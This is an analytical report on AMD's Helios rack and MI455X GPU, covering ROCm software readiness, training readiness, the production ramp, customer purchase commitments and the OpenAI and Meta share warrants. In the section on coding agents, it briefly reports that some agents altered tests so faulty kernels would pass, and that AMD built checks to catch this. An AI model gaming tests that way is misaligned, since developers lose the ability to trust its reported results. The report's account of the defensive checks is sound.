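At the launch, AMD said PyTorch, Hugging Face, vLLM and SGLang were "already enabled on MI455X and seeing great results", but gave no speeds for the individual frameworks. The claim that they are enabled is compatible with the audit, because a framework is enabled once it runs on a chip, even if the fastest kernels, the tests and wide expert parallelism are still missing.

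AMD's largest customers depend less on the public frameworks. OpenAI was working with AMD to tune GPT-class models for the MI455X and Helios, using Triton. Anthropic agreed to a multiyear engineering project in which both companies use the AI model Claude to tune software for AMD's GPUs and speed up the development of ROCm. Tom Brown, who leads Anthropic's computing work, described using Claude over a weekend to get the company's internal inference software running on AMD hardware.

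Brown's account is good evidence that a lab can move its inference software to AMD quickly. But getting software to run is the first step, and Shan and colleagues don't say how fast it ran or which AMD chip Anthropic used. The port also relied on Anthropic's own engineers and code. A smaller company that uses vLLM needs AMD and the vLLM developers to do that work.

### What AMD has released since August

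AMD released ROCm 10 in August and made ROCm.AI generally available at the same time. ROCm.AI helps coding agents (AI systems that write and run code) work with AMD hardware. One component, Hyperloom, finds the slowest parts of an inference job, tries changes to them, and checks the speed and correctness of the result. Another component gives instructions for AMD's tools to agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

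AMD credits ROCm.AI with an average of 3.3 times the inference performance of ROCm 7 and 2.4 times the training performance, according to StorageReview's *AMD ROCm 10 Arrives With ROCm.AI GA*. The system listed for the test had eight MI355X GPUs, so the figures don't describe Helios. AMD also changed the serving software between the two measurements, from SGLang to ATOM for one model and from vLLM 0.16 to 0.22 for another. Customers who upgrade can benefit from all these improvements, but the comparison doesn't show how much ROCm.AI contributed.

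Two more releases followed. AMD's *ROCm Core SDK 10.1.0 release notes* (2026), from October 5, emphasize inference and developer tools. Version 10.2 came out on November 18, nearly four months after Helios launched. In AMD's *ROCm Core SDK 10.2.0 release notes* (2026), the table of compatible drivers and firmware includes the MI350 series and older data center GPUs, but not the MI455X. The notes also limit vLLM and SGLang to a list of chips that excludes the MI455X. AMD's *ROCm 10.2.0 compatibility matrix* (2026) lists nothing newer than the MI350 series.

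AMD was nevertheless adding support for the new chip to the public code. Version 10.2 lets developers measure what the MI455X's hardware is doing while a program runs, and AMD's matrix library has a new feature that works on the chip. The monitoring tool recognizes HBM4 and reports failed links in the UALoE network. AMD says GPUs missing from its list may work with its nightly builds.

AMD has run inference on the rack. ServerNews' *AMD представила ускорители Instinct MI450X с уменьшенным объёмом памяти* (2026) reports that the 21,333 tokens per second per GPU that Hart reported for DeepSeek-R1 came from AMD's own test of a Helios system. AMD announced the result on November 12, which explains why it was missing from the official September results. AMD therefore had fast kernels for at least one large model, but a per-GPU figure doesn't show whether each copy of the model ran on four GPUs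 or all 72.

AMD can give its largest customers software before it adds the chip to a public list, so the MI455X's absence from the list doesn't prove that Helios lacks working software. A company without its own kernel engineers should still treat that absence as a warning, because it needs a combination of firmware, driver and framework that AMD has tested and will support. In November, AMD's public documentation didn't include one for the MI455X. Peddie (2026), in *AMD targets cloud training and inference*, considered AMD's inference throughput competitive but advised buyers to start from their own workload and judge the complete system against acceptance criteria.

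### Whether coding agents erode CUDA's advantage

Nvidia's lead in software comes from almost two decades of CUDA kernels and libraries, and from the many engineers who know how to write them. If coding agents can do that work, a company with fewer engineers can catch up faster. AMD's code may suit agents particularly well because they can read and change its compiler and most of its kernels, which are open source.

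SemiAnalysis, with a team it counts as two and a half engineers, uses AI agents to get new models running on many kinds of GPU on the day the models are released. An agent finds the published instructions, starts a test, reads any errors and often writes the fix. Some of these fixes are now part of vLLM. GEAK, AMD's agent for writing kernels, rewrote a single type of kernel and sped up one model on the MI355X by about 22 percent. It did less well on mixture-of-experts kernels, where gains stopped at about 10 percent.

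Some agents also cheated by changing the test so that a wrong kernel would pass, so AMD added a mode that discards such edits. Another AMD tool looks for code that only prints "PASS". Developers therefore can't trust an agent's reported speedup without a separate check on real hardware.

The main objection to the argument is that agents increase the demand for the hardware AMD is short of, because an engineer may run dozens of agents at once and each needs GPUs to test its code. The shortage matters most for work that involves many GPUs. AMD's 2,000 additional MI355Xs could test 2,000 single-GPU kernels at once, but only 31 setups that spread a model's experts over 64 GPUs. Testing software for Helios requires a rack that sells for more than $5 million, and AMD can't ship the racks it keeps for its own engineers to customers. Simulators can replace some of these tests, but not the final check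 of speed and reliability.

Agents are therefore likely to reduce CUDA's advantage in single-GPU kernels first. They help less with software for a whole rack until AMD has more racks to test on. Nvidia's engineers can also use the same agents, with far more GPUs. AMD's largest customers could make up part of the difference by testing on racks they have bought, but other buyers benefit only if those customers' improvements are added to the public code.

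### Training

AMD says it designed Helios for "frontier-model training" as well as inference, at scales from one rack to a cluster. In its launch statement, AMD said its partners use its systems for both, but the work it described was tuning and testing models and included no training run on Helios. On an earnings call earlier in the year, Lisa Su said customers wanted the MI450 series for both purposes, "although the largest deployments are for inference", as Mujtaba reported in *AMD Has Begun Sampling MI450 GPUs*.

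Good inference software covers only part of what training needs. Training also needs kernels that work backward through every layer after a prediction to calculate how each parameter should change. The GPUs then combine their results before the next step, so RCCL has to work efficiently across the whole cluster. In July, Shan and colleagues found that PyTorch's FP8 kernel for multiplying many experts at once didn't yet work on the MI455X, and that its attention kernels were only a preview. Labs can write their own replacements, but a buyer who relies on standard PyTorch can't assume that AMD has finished these kernels.

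Errors can also do more lasting damage in training than in inference. A faulty inference kernel spoils answers until the operator replaces it. In training, every step starts from the parameters the previous step produced, so an error carries forward. A fault like the one AMD fixed in June could distort a model for days before anyone noticed, and the developer would have to return to a checkpoint saved before the fault began.

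Hardware failures add up quickly in a large cluster. Consider a job on 100 Helios racks, which have 1,800 compute trays, and assume that each tray fails once every two years on average. The job then loses a tray about 2.5 times a day. If it saves a checkpoint every hour, each failure costs about 30 minutes of work on average, plus the time to restart:

| Time to restart | Lost per failure | Share of the cluster's time lost |
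|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 45 minutes | 8% |
| 1 hour | 1.5 hours | 15% |
| 2 hours | 2.5 hours | 26% |

The example assumes a failure rate, but it shows that software that restarts training slowly after a failure could easily cancel out Helios's 15 percent lead over Vera Rubin in peak training speed.

By early December 2026, no customer had publicly reported training a frontier model on Helios. Meta had begun testing its workloads on the racks by July, but AMD didn't specify whether they included training. Most of Meta's orders are for the half-size chip, and Shan and colleagues say that TBD Lab, a Meta AI group, has no interest in that chip and would prefer Rubin. The ported software that Brown described was for inference. OpenAI expected its first Helios systems to come online in the fourth quarter. That left little time for a long training run, so the lack of results is not evidence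 that Helios trains badly.

Buyers have only AMD's specifications and simulations for judging whether Helios is ready for frontier training. Convincing evidence would be a training run lasting several weeks on many racks, with measurements of its speed and the hours lost to failures, and a check that the model learns as well as it does on Nvidia's hardware. A company that has to commit to a training cluster before such a run exists could make part of its payment depend on the cluster passing one.

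## What "full production" meant and what was delivered

When Lisa Su said on July 23 that Helios was "in full production", AMD had not yet begun shipping it. The first shipments followed about two months later, on schedule. AMD has not published how many racks it has delivered, so buyers have to judge production progress from indirect evidence.

### The stages from sample to steady output

Companies use "production" and "shipping" loosely. Killian, in *AMD Says Report Of Delayed Instinct MI455X AI Accelerator Launch*, points out that a chip "shipment" can be anything from an early test sample to deliveries in bulk. For a rack, a buyer needs to tell six stages apart:

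| Stage | What has happened | What a buyer still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering samples | Early chips or racks exist for testing | Whether the design will change |
| Chips in production | Factories are making the final chip for sale | Whether manufacturers can build reliable racks around it |
| First revenue shipment | A customer owes money for delivered hardware | Whether it works at the customer's site |
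| Rack powered on at a customer | The rack has power, coolant and a network, and runs software | Whether it is stable enough for live work |
| Rack serving real users | The customer depends on its output | Whether hundreds more will arrive on time |
| Large steady output | Factories deliver at a high, predictable rate | How the racks hold up over several years |

The stages can overlap. A customer may test sample racks for months before it receives one from the production line, and AMD can ship chips to a manufacturer weeks before anyone has a finished rack. Before putting a new rack into full use, operators usually compare its output with that of a system they trust, run it at full load to expose weak parts, and then give it a small share of real requests.

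Whether output is large depends on how much customers have ordered. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports that an analyst on AMD's November earnings call asked about roughly 3 gigawatts of AMD deployments planned for 2027. At about 3 kilowatts per GPU, a Helios rack needs 216 kilowatts, so 3 gigawatts would take almost 14,000 racks, or about 270 a week over the year. The estimate is rough, and some of that power may go to other AMD systems, but it gives an idea of how much AMD still has to deliver after its first few racks.

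### The dispute in February

In February 2026, SemiAnalysis predicted that AMD would produce engineering samples and a low volume of Helios racks in the second half of the year. Because of manufacturing delays, it expected mass production and the first "production tokens" (output for real use rather than tests) only by the second quarter of 2027.

AMD rejected this at once. Tom's Hardware's *AMD denies report of MI455X delays* reported that Anush Elangovan, who runs AMD's software development, told SemiAnalysis that its assessment was wrong and Helios was "on target for 2H 2026". In another post, which Killian quotes, Elangovan specified that the MI455X was on target for "shipments" in that period.

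Elangovan and SemiAnalysis could both have been right. If AMD shipped 20 racks in December 2026 and reached hundreds a week the following May, Elangovan would have been right about shipments and SemiAnalysis about low volume in 2026 and mass production in 2027. Killian also noticed this difference between the claims and, on the most generous reading, took Elangovan to mean that customers would receive finished chips in 2026.

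Forrest Norrod, who runs AMD's data center business, made a stronger claim on a conference call that month. He expressed high confidence in "ramping Helios in high volume" in the second half, according to The Next Platform's *AMD Says “Helios” Racks And MI400 Series GPUs On Track*. That is much harder to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's forecast, but even this disagreement is difficult to settle because neither side attached a number to "high" or "low" volume.

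The Next Platform found the reported delay puzzling because AMD hadn't mentioned one in its quarterly results on February 3. Keeping quiet about a delay that serious would have put AMD in trouble with the US securities regulator, which is a fair reason to think AMD believed its own schedule. But the target was "the second half", so AMD could have slipped from July to December without missing it.

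Rumors also circulated that the rack had a heat problem. Norrod denied any significant one and said AMD had dealt with the thermal risks long before. Doug Huang, a co-founder of ZT Systems who now leads AMD's data center platform engineering, said engineers put hot plates in the racks in place of the CPUs and GPUs to test the cooling and the fit before the real chips came back from the factory. AMD does much of this work in parallel because it doesn't have time to finish each step before starting the next.

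This is good evidence on cooling, but hot plates can't test the rack's data signals at 200 gigabits per second. Engineers need real GPUs, switches and cables working together to test those fully. The problems that SemiAnalysis described five months later were in the wiring and assembly, which Norrod's denial about heat didn't cover.

UALink probably didn't cause the reported Helios delay, because Helios doesn't need UALink switches. Tom's Hardware raised it as another possible cause after Astera Labs, which develops connectivity chips, said that the first customer platforms using UALink would ramp in 2027.

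### What AMD announced in July

On launch day, AMD described Helios in its press release as "now in production", while Su called it "in full production" on stage and said shipments would start at the end of the third quarter. Converge Digest reported that a broader ramp would follow in the fourth quarter.

Su probably used "full production" to mean that AMD had a final design and that factories were making it for sale. The phrase could also suggest factories running at their planned capacity, but that doesn't fit a product that AMD had yet to ship and planned to ramp up later in the year. Based on the July statement, Helios was at the chips in production stage on the scale above, with the first racks in assembly.

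The statement was still of some use to buyers, because a serious fault in a chip can force its designer to change the silicon and restart manufacturing, which takes months. By July, AMD was evidently confident that it wouldn't have to. But buyers learned little from the statement beyond what the shipping date already implied. A chip this complex takes months to make and package, so the GPUs for racks due in late September had to be in production by July anyway.

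The other statements that day were plans or tests. AMD's release mentioned workload tests by Meta, so some working racks, presumably early units, existed two months before the first scheduled shipments. The Straits Times reported that Sachin Katti, who oversees computing strategy at OpenAI, expected to deploy Helios "at massive scale" from near the end of the year and to speed up deployment through 2027.

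AMD (2026) said in its second-quarter results, published on August 4, that it was entering the second half of the year as "Helios begins to ramp". It forecast third-quarter revenue of about $13 billion, up 13 percent from the second quarter. That modest increase fits a product that would start shipping in the quarter's last weeks.

### Problems on the production line

Two days after the launch, Shan and colleagues reported that Helios production was ramping up slowly and with difficulty. They based this on supply-chain checks and their own engineering analysis, and named three problems: trays full of cables, retimers that need tuning, and a backplane (the bundle of cables at the back of the rack) that wasn't reliable enough. They gave no failure rates or weekly output, so readers can't tell how severe the problems were.

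The cables slow down assembly. Each compute tray is only about 1.75 inches high, and up to 12 cables between the GPUs and network cards share that space with coolant tubes and power cables. A rack can have 216 of these GPU-to-network cables in its compute trays, in addition to the thousands of wire pairs in its switch trays. Workers may not discover a bad connection until they test the finished tray.

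The retimers take time to tune when technicians first start a rack, because the best settings can vary with the length and quality of the wiring. Shan and colleagues expect tuning more than 550 of them per rack to be very tedious. At one minute each, tuning them one after another would take over nine hours. Software could tune many at once, but engineers would first have to develop a procedure that works on every rack.

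Backplane reliability is a matter of large numbers. The backplane has 10,368 wire pairs, so even a very low fault rate affects many racks. This table assumes that faults occur independently:

| Chance that a wire pair is faulty | Racks with no faulty pair |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 35% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% |

A manufacturer can usually repair a bad connection, so it wouldn't have to scrap the other racks. But it has to find each fault, fix it and retest the rack, while the rack occupies a test position needed for the next one.

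At 270 racks a week, manufacturers would finish about 38 a day. If each rack spent four days in testing, they would need about 150 test positions, each with liquid cooling and more than 200 kilowatts of power. If repairs and tuning extended testing to 10 days, those 150 positions could handle only 15 racks a day. AMD could then deliver less than half of what it planned, even with plenty of GPUs and orders.

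These problems don't prevent a company from shipping its first racks on time, because skilled engineers can repair and tune a few dozen by hand. The problems matter more as output grows and production workers have to get the same result every day.

The Next Platform reports that AMD tests each component, the assembled rack, and whether the rack can survive the trip to a customer. These tests should stop many bad racks from reaching customers, but they don't make racks faster to build, and a rack that fails takes longer than one that passes.

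### What customers had received by November

On November 3, Su told analysts that AMD had started shipping the MI455X "in volume" during the third quarter. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had brought their first Helios racks online quickly, and customers were running their latest models and workloads on them, according to Kovar. *AMD expands server CPU ambitions* (Hsiao, 2026) described the deliveries as the "first revenue shipments of Helios systems". AMD's quarter ended in late September, so the company kept to the date Su gave in July.

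Su's "in volume" referred to the MI455X chip. Su's only statement about racks was that customers had their first ones online. The difference matters because AMD relies on other companies to assemble the racks. A shipment of 7,200 GPUs would be enough for only 100 racks, and some of those could still be waiting at a manufacturer for cables or tests.

Press reports from the same week describe Meta's progress differently. 박 (2026), in *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장*, cites Reuters as reporting that Meta was testing early systems. 金融界's *AMD强势安抚华尔街AI焦虑* (2026), a Chinese analysis of AMD's results, also reports that Meta was testing the first systems, but lists Meta among the five companies running models on Helios. Wheatley (2026), in *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth*, wrote that Meta had said in late October that its first racks were "already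 up and running". Wheatley calls these racks Helion, a separate AMD rack design built around CPUs, but this is probably a slip because the passage is about Helios.

These accounts are compatible, because a company can run its newest model on a rack to test the rack. Together they show that Meta had racks powered on, and according to Su's statement, the other four customers were at the same stage. They don't show that any of the five was using Helios to serve the public. Su also reported "very strong performance" without giving figures.

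Tom Brown's account of moving Anthropic's inference software to AMD over a weekend doesn't show how quickly a customer can start up a Helios rack, because the work used older hardware. In November, Su said it used racks of MI355X GPUs, according to a Chinese translation of the call in 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026).

By November, Elangovan had been right about shipments in the second half. SemiAnalysis's forecast for the first production tokens could still come true if customers were only testing their racks, but if any customer was already serving users, those tokens came at least a quarter earlier than forecast. SemiAnalysis's prediction of mass production in the second quarter of 2027 is also still open. In the translated call, Su said the ramps of Helios, the MI450 series and the Venice CPU were in their early stages, which doesn't sound like the high volume that Norrod promised. But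 she expected Helios deployments to rise substantially in the fourth quarter, so Norrod's promise depends on the last months of the year.

### What AMD's revenue shows about racks

AMD's data center revenue was $8.546 billion in the third quarter, up 97 percent from a year earlier and 27 percent from the second quarter (Blackwood, 2026, *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*). This figure includes Helios, EPYC server CPUs and older Instinct GPUs, and AMD didn't report Helios revenue separately. AMD attributed the growth to both demand for EPYC and the launch of the MI450 series.

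Data center revenue gives a rough idea of how many racks AMD delivered. It rose by about $1.8 billion from the second quarter to the third. If the whole increase came from complete Helios racks at $5.25 million each, AMD sold about 350 of them. A pace of 270 a week would require AMD to deliver that many every nine days. The actual number was probably lower, since CPU sales contributed to the growth. It could have been higher if sales of older GPUs fell, or if another company sold the racks and AMD received only part of the price.

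AMD's forecast points to a much larger increase in the fourth quarter. The company expects total revenue of about $17 billion, plus or minus 3 percent, compared with $13.4 billion in the third quarter. It also expects AI hardware revenue to exceed server CPU revenue for the first time, 东方财富网 reports.

Together, these two forecasts imply a minimum for AI sales. AMD's other businesses brought in $4.8 billion in the third quarter. If they bring in the same in the fourth quarter, data center revenue would be about $12.2 billion, and more than half of that, over $6.1 billion, would come from AI hardware. In the third quarter, AI hardware brought in less than half of $8.5 billion, or under $4.3 billion, so AI revenue would grow by more than 40 percent. Helios would be the obvious source of that growth, though AI revenue also includes sales of the MI355X.

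Even if AMD reaches that target, revenue will not show that the racks work, because a supplier can usually record a sale when the customer takes control of the hardware, which may be before the rack is running. 金融界 says that customers' deployment, AMD's supply and the acceptance of finished systems all affect when an order becomes revenue. It advises investors to watch fourth-quarter shipments instead of orders and partnership agreements.

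Two other figures in AMD's third-quarter results are ambiguous. Inventory rose to $11.5 billion, and free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and investing in equipment, fell 64 percent from a year earlier to $554 million. Analysts had expected nearly $2 billion. AMD may have been buying memory and other parts months ahead of a production increase, or finished GPUs may have been piling up because manufacturers couldn't build racks fast enough. Either would use up cash and raise inventory, so the results alone don't show which happened.

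AMD also expects its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products) to fall from 56 to about 55 percent. 金融界 connects this with the cost of memory, packaging and system integration as AMD ramps up Helios and its GPUs. A one-point drop is consistent with more racks in AMD's sales, but it is too small to show how many.

### Deliveries from HPE, Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro

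Most companies that aren't giant AI labs or cloud providers will buy Helios from a server maker. On November 3, Su said she expected HPE, Dell, Lenovo, Supermicro and others to begin shipping systems in the fourth quarter. The five customers' first racks therefore probably came through other manufacturers. In July, AMD named Sanmina and Wiwynn as infrastructure partners, separately from the established server brands. Dell wasn't on the July list, so its appearance in November suggests AMD had found another seller.

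HPE had not confirmed a delivery by the start of December. EconoTimes' *HPE Among First to Ship AMD Helios Racks Globally With Juniper Networking* reported on December 2 only that HPE planned to be among the first, despite the headline. HPE's first Helios order, from the cloud company Vultr, is worth $1.2 billion, and HPE has not disclosed when it will ship the racks or record the revenue. At $5.25 million per rack, the order would cover at most about 230 racks, and fewer in practice because the $1.2 billion also covers networking equipment and software.

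Su's fourth-quarter date for Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro is their supplier's forecast and doesn't confirm that any of them has shipped. AMD's quarter runs until late December, so all four could still meet the date. They could do so by shipping one rack each, however, which would give a customer near the back of the queue little indication of its own delivery date.

HPE's racks also have their own risks. They use HPE's own switch, so its engineers have to test a different combination of parts from those in other versions of Helios. Good results at Meta or OpenAI are therefore only partial evidence that HPE's version will start up smoothly.

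### Vera Rubin on the same scale

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in early January 2026 that Vera Rubin was in production, more than six months before Su said the same of Helios. Huang's statement needs the same caution, because Nvidia's rack was at an earlier stage than its chips, which were in production. Tom's Hardware noted in February that Nvidia still had to finalize the design of its server and rack and get customers to approve them before it could ship in volume.

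The best early estimate of first shipments came from the investment bank Evercore ISI. In a February note that Tom's Hardware quoted, Evercore wrote that some people would not be surprised if Nvidia shipped Rubin by the end of June, three to six months ahead of schedule. At the time, Nvidia's suppliers had not yet solved their problems with HBM4.

| | Helios | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Company says it is in production | July 23, 2026 | Early January 2026 |
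| First shipments | Third quarter of 2026 | Possibly by the end of June 2026 (forecast) |
| Company publishes a measured result for a large model | November 2026 | By August 2026 |
| Mass production | By the second quarter of 2027 (SemiAnalysis forecast) | Before Helios (SemiAnalysis forecast) |

On these dates, Nvidia announced production more than six months before AMD, but its lead in first shipments was only about three months if Evercore's forecast was right. The gap between announcements probably overstates Nvidia's real lead, because the two companies seem to have used "production" for different points in the process. AMD planned to ship about two months after its announcement, while even the optimistic forecast had Nvidia shipping almost six months after its own. If Nvidia instead shipped on its original schedule, the gap in first shipments could have been much smaller or even zero.

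The dates of the published speed tests also suggest a lead of about three months. They show when each company had a system fast enough to advertise, but not when customers received their systems.

Nvidia's lead could be greater in steady high-volume production, which matters most to a customer that needs hundreds of racks. In July, Shan and colleagues expected Vera Rubin to be generating tokens at scale before Helios, even after Nvidia's memory delays. Vera Rubin's cable-free trays should also be faster to assemble, and Nvidia's suppliers have more experience with such racks. But a July forecast doesn't show how many racks either company was shipping by December. A buyer comparing the two should ask each company for its recent weekly deliveries and its next available delivery date.

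### Signs of a slow ramp

The first firm evidence should come with AMD's fourth-quarter results, which the company released on February 3 last time. Until then, and in the months after, several things would suggest that production is behind plan:

- AI revenue fails to overtake server CPU revenue in the fourth quarter. AMD could still reach $17 billion in total by selling more CPUs, so the total alone isn't enough.
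- Inventory keeps growing while AI revenue falls short. That would suggest that AMD has the parts but that its partners can't turn them into working racks.
- AMD continues to report chips shipped "in volume" without saying how many racks customers have accepted.
- Server makers move their first deliveries into 2027, or ship a few racks to one customer and give later dates to everyone else.
- Customers still speak of testing their first racks in the spring of 2027, and cloud providers don't offer Helios for general rental.
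- AMD or a manufacturer changes the cables, retimers or backplane after shipments have begun. A revision could improve later racks, but it would slow production at first and might require repairs to racks already in use.

A buyer that has already received some racks has better evidence than any of these. It can record how many days each rack takes from arrival to the end of its acceptance test, and how many connections needed repair. Both figures should fall from one batch to the next. If the fiftieth rack takes as long as the fifth, the manufacturer is probably still fixing each one by hand.

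Late deployments aren't always AMD's fault. A finished rack can sit in a warehouse because the customer's building has no power or cooling ready, and from outside this looks much like a production delay. If buildings with power and cooling are standing empty, the problem is in production, but more factory output won't help when finished racks are already waiting for buildings.

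## Who committed to buy Helios, and what the share warrants do to the price

OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have announced plans to buy up to 14 gigawatts of AMD GPUs between them. AMD has disclosed binding commitments for only two of those gigawatts, one from OpenAI and one from Meta. Both companies also hold warrants, which are rights to buy AMD shares at a fixed price. The warrants could return much of what the two companies spend, so their orders are weak evidence that Helios is worth its price to a buyer without a warrant.

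### What each customer has agreed to

A gigawatt commitment measures a purchase by the hardware's electrical power, not the number of chips. At about 3 kilowatts per GPU, a gigawatt is roughly 333,000 GPUs, or 4,630 Helios racks. AMD did not file its purchase agreement with OpenAI, so outsiders can't check whether a gigawatt covers only the racks or also their cooling.

| Customer | Announced size | Announced schedule | Disclosed as binding |
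|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 GW | First gigawatt from the second half of 2026; online from the fourth quarter, accelerating through 2027 | First gigawatt |
| Meta | 6 GW | First gigawatt from the second half of 2026 | First gigawatt |
| Anthropic | Up to 2 GW | No dates in AMD's launch release | Nothing |
| Microsoft | No size given | No dates in AMD's launch release | Nothing |
| Oracle | 50,000 GPUs at first | From the third quarter of 2026 | Nothing |
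| Vultr | $1.2 billion order through HPE | No date given | Terms not disclosed |
| Cirrascale, HUMAIN, Tensorwave | No size given | No dates in AMD's launch release | Nothing |

On October 5, 2025, OpenAI committed to buy one gigawatt of AMD's MI450-series GPUs, directly or through other companies, according to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice US companies file after a major event. The remaining five gigawatts in the deal can be any Instinct GPUs, and AMD disclosed no obligation for OpenAI to buy them. AMD (2025) describes itself as "a core preferred partner" of OpenAI, which leaves OpenAI free to buy from others.

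The dates for OpenAI are all starting dates, and AMD's announcements don't include a completion date for the first gigawatt. If OpenAI installed that gigawatt evenly over 2027, it would need about 89 racks a week. In November 2025, Lisa Su said the two companies were planning several quarters ahead to make sure power and parts would be available, according to Constellation Research's *AMD's data center, PC units shine in Q3* (2025).

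Meta committed on February 23, 2026, by amending a 2023 purchase agreement. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2026) describes the binding part as one gigawatt "equivalent" of "certain" Instinct GPUs. Latham & Watkins, AMD's law firm on the deal, expected shipments to begin in the second half of 2026. According to ABI Research, Su warned that a tight supply chain could affect the timing.

Anthropic's agreement came on July 22, the day before the Helios launch. According to AMD, it covers "up to 2 gigawatts" of MI455X GPUs in Helios racks. That wording sets no minimum, so Anthropic could buy far less without breaking any commitment AMD has made public. But the agreement is for the standard chip and rack, so it is more relevant to other Helios buyers than Meta's agreement.

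Oracle plans to rent Helios to the public through its cloud. Oracle's first 50,000 GPUs would fill about 694 racks and draw about 150 megawatts, less than a sixth of OpenAI's first gigawatt. The order is easier to interpret than the larger ones because Oracle and AMD stated it in GPUs.

Microsoft had stopped buying AMD's AI chips before it decided to buy Helios. Shan and colleagues say it dropped AMD after the MI300X because of unreliable memory from Samsung and poor software, and skipped the next two chips. They believe OpenAI will be the main user of Microsoft's Helios racks. Most of the smaller cloud companies on AMD's customer list, which AMD (2026) repeated in its August results, have not said how much they plan to buy.

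Adding these figures together could count some racks twice. OpenAI's purchases through approved third parties count toward its six gigawatts, so a rack that Microsoft buys for OpenAI's use could appear in both companies' plans. Meta's agreement also allows third-party purchases, but only for Meta's sole benefit.

Much of the 14 gigawatts may also be for later hardware. OpenAI's and Meta's agreements cover several generations, and AMD plans to release its MI500 GPUs in 2027 and the MI600 in 2028. An estimate of demand for today's rack would start with the two binding gigawatts, Oracle's initial order and whatever part of its two gigawatts Anthropic takes. Even some of Meta's binding gigawatt won't be standard Helios racks.

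### Meta's smaller chip

At the time of the deal, Su said AMD would ship Meta a custom accelerator based on the MI450, according to Tom's Hardware. According to Shan and colleagues, this half-size chip makes up most of Meta's MI455X orders. It has 144 GB of memory, a third as much as the MI455X, because it has half as many memory stacks and each stack has eight layers instead of 12.

Meta's chip would have about 20 petaflops of dense FP4 compute and 11.7 TB/s of memory bandwidth if its parts run as fast as the MI455X's. Those figures are a little over 40 percent below Rubin's 35 petaflops and 39 percent below its revised 19.2 TB/s. The trillion-parameter model from the earlier memory example, which takes up 531 GB, would need four of Meta's chips for its weights alone, while two MI455Xs could hold it with plenty of room left over.

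The smaller chip makes sense for recommendation systems, which choose the posts, videos and advertisements each person sees. These systems look up data about people and content in very large tables and do relatively little arithmetic with each entry. CPUs prepare much of the data, so engineers may want more CPU power for each GPU, and halving the GPU is one way to get it. Nvidia made a similar change for Meta in a version of its GB200 rack called Ariel.

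Meta's rack also has different switches. Shan and colleagues count six, each with half the capacity of those in the standard rack. If those six carry all the scale-up traffic for 72 GPUs, each GPU gets at most about 0.53 TB/s in each direction, compared with 1.8 TB/s in standard Helios. That would be a serious disadvantage for a language model spread across the whole rack.

According to Shan and colleagues, Meta's recommendation teams chose the custom GPU's design before the company set up TBD Lab, its group for advanced language models. ICT Business described the GPU as designed for "large-scale AI training and inference", which isn't necessarily an endorsement of Helios for frontier models, because recommendation systems need training too. A successful deployment would show that AMD can manufacture related chips in large numbers and keep them running, but would provide little evidence of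 how well 72 full-size GPUs train a frontier model.

Meta could still buy more of the standard chip. Shan and colleagues urge AMD to work directly with TBD Lab, and they expect the full MI455X to be competitive with Vera Rubin. AMD's filing doesn't specify which GPUs qualify for Meta's binding gigawatt, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta could switch its existing order.

Meta's choice may help other buyers. Each of Meta's GPUs uses a third as many layers of HBM4 as an MI455X, which leaves AMD more of that memory for standard racks.

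### How the warrants work

Meta and OpenAI have almost identical warrants:

| | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum number of shares | 160 million | 160 million |
| Price per share | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| First shares vest | After delivery of the first gigawatt | On shipment of the first gigawatt |
| Purchases needed for all shares | 6 GW | 6 GW |
| Share-price target for the last group | $600 | $600 |
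| Expires | October 5, 2030 | February 23, 2031 |

The shares vest in groups called tranches, meaning the customer earns the right to them one group at a time. Each tranche depends on both GPU purchases and AMD's share price. The customer must then meet further "technical and commercial conditions" before it can exercise the warrant and receive the shares.

AMD blacked out the full vesting schedule and the exercise conditions in OpenAI's warrant. It disclosed the $600 target for the last tranche, but not the size of each tranche or the targets for the earlier ones. Anyone calculating a partial rebate therefore has to assume those sizes and targets.

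The difference between shipment and delivery could affect when customers receive their shares. Meta can meet the purchase condition for its first tranche when the hardware leaves the supplier, even if Meta's buildings aren't ready, but OpenAI has to wait for delivery. OpenAI says its first tranche vests with the first gigawatt's "deployment", a looser term that could suggest working racks, but AMD's filing is the better guide to the condition.

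All 160 million shares would cost OpenAI $1.6 million in total, and it can pay by giving up some of the shares instead of cash. At $600 a share, it would give up only about 2,667. OpenAI can then sell the rest on the stock market, subject to securities laws and some restrictions on large private buyers. It could use the proceeds to pay for more AMD hardware.

If OpenAI stops after the first gigawatt, it can't earn the remaining tranches of shares. If each of the six gigawatts earns an equal tranche of about 26.7 million shares, the remaining five tranches would be worth about $60 billion at AMD's early December share price. OpenAI has disclosed no obligation to buy the other five gigawatts, but the shares would give it a strong reason to do so.

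### Testing the 105 percent rebate

Shan and colleagues say that AMD is giving OpenAI and Meta "close to a 105% equity rebate discount". They specify that the full rebate requires enough GPU purchases and a share price of $600. At that price, each warrant is worth:

160 million × $600 = $96 billion

Dividing by six gigawatts gives $16 billion per gigawatt. At 3 kilowatts per GPU, that is $48,000 per GPU, or about $3.46 million per rack.

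The $96 billion would be 105 percent of the purchases only if six gigawatts cost $91.4 billion, which is $15.2 billion per gigawatt, or about $3.3 million per rack. But the reported price of a Helios rack is $5 million to $5.5 million. At the midpoint, six gigawatts would cost about $146 billion, and the $96 billion would be a 66 percent rebate.

The gap may exist because AMD doesn't receive the whole price of a rack. Other companies build and sell the systems, and they pay for switches, cables and assembly. If AMD received $3.3 million of a $5.25 million rack, the warrant would return 105 percent of AMD's revenue but only 66 percent of the customer's payment. Each gigawatt would also cover fewer racks if it included cooling. If cooling and other equipment added 30 percent to the racks' power use, the rebate would rise to about 86 percent of the rack price.

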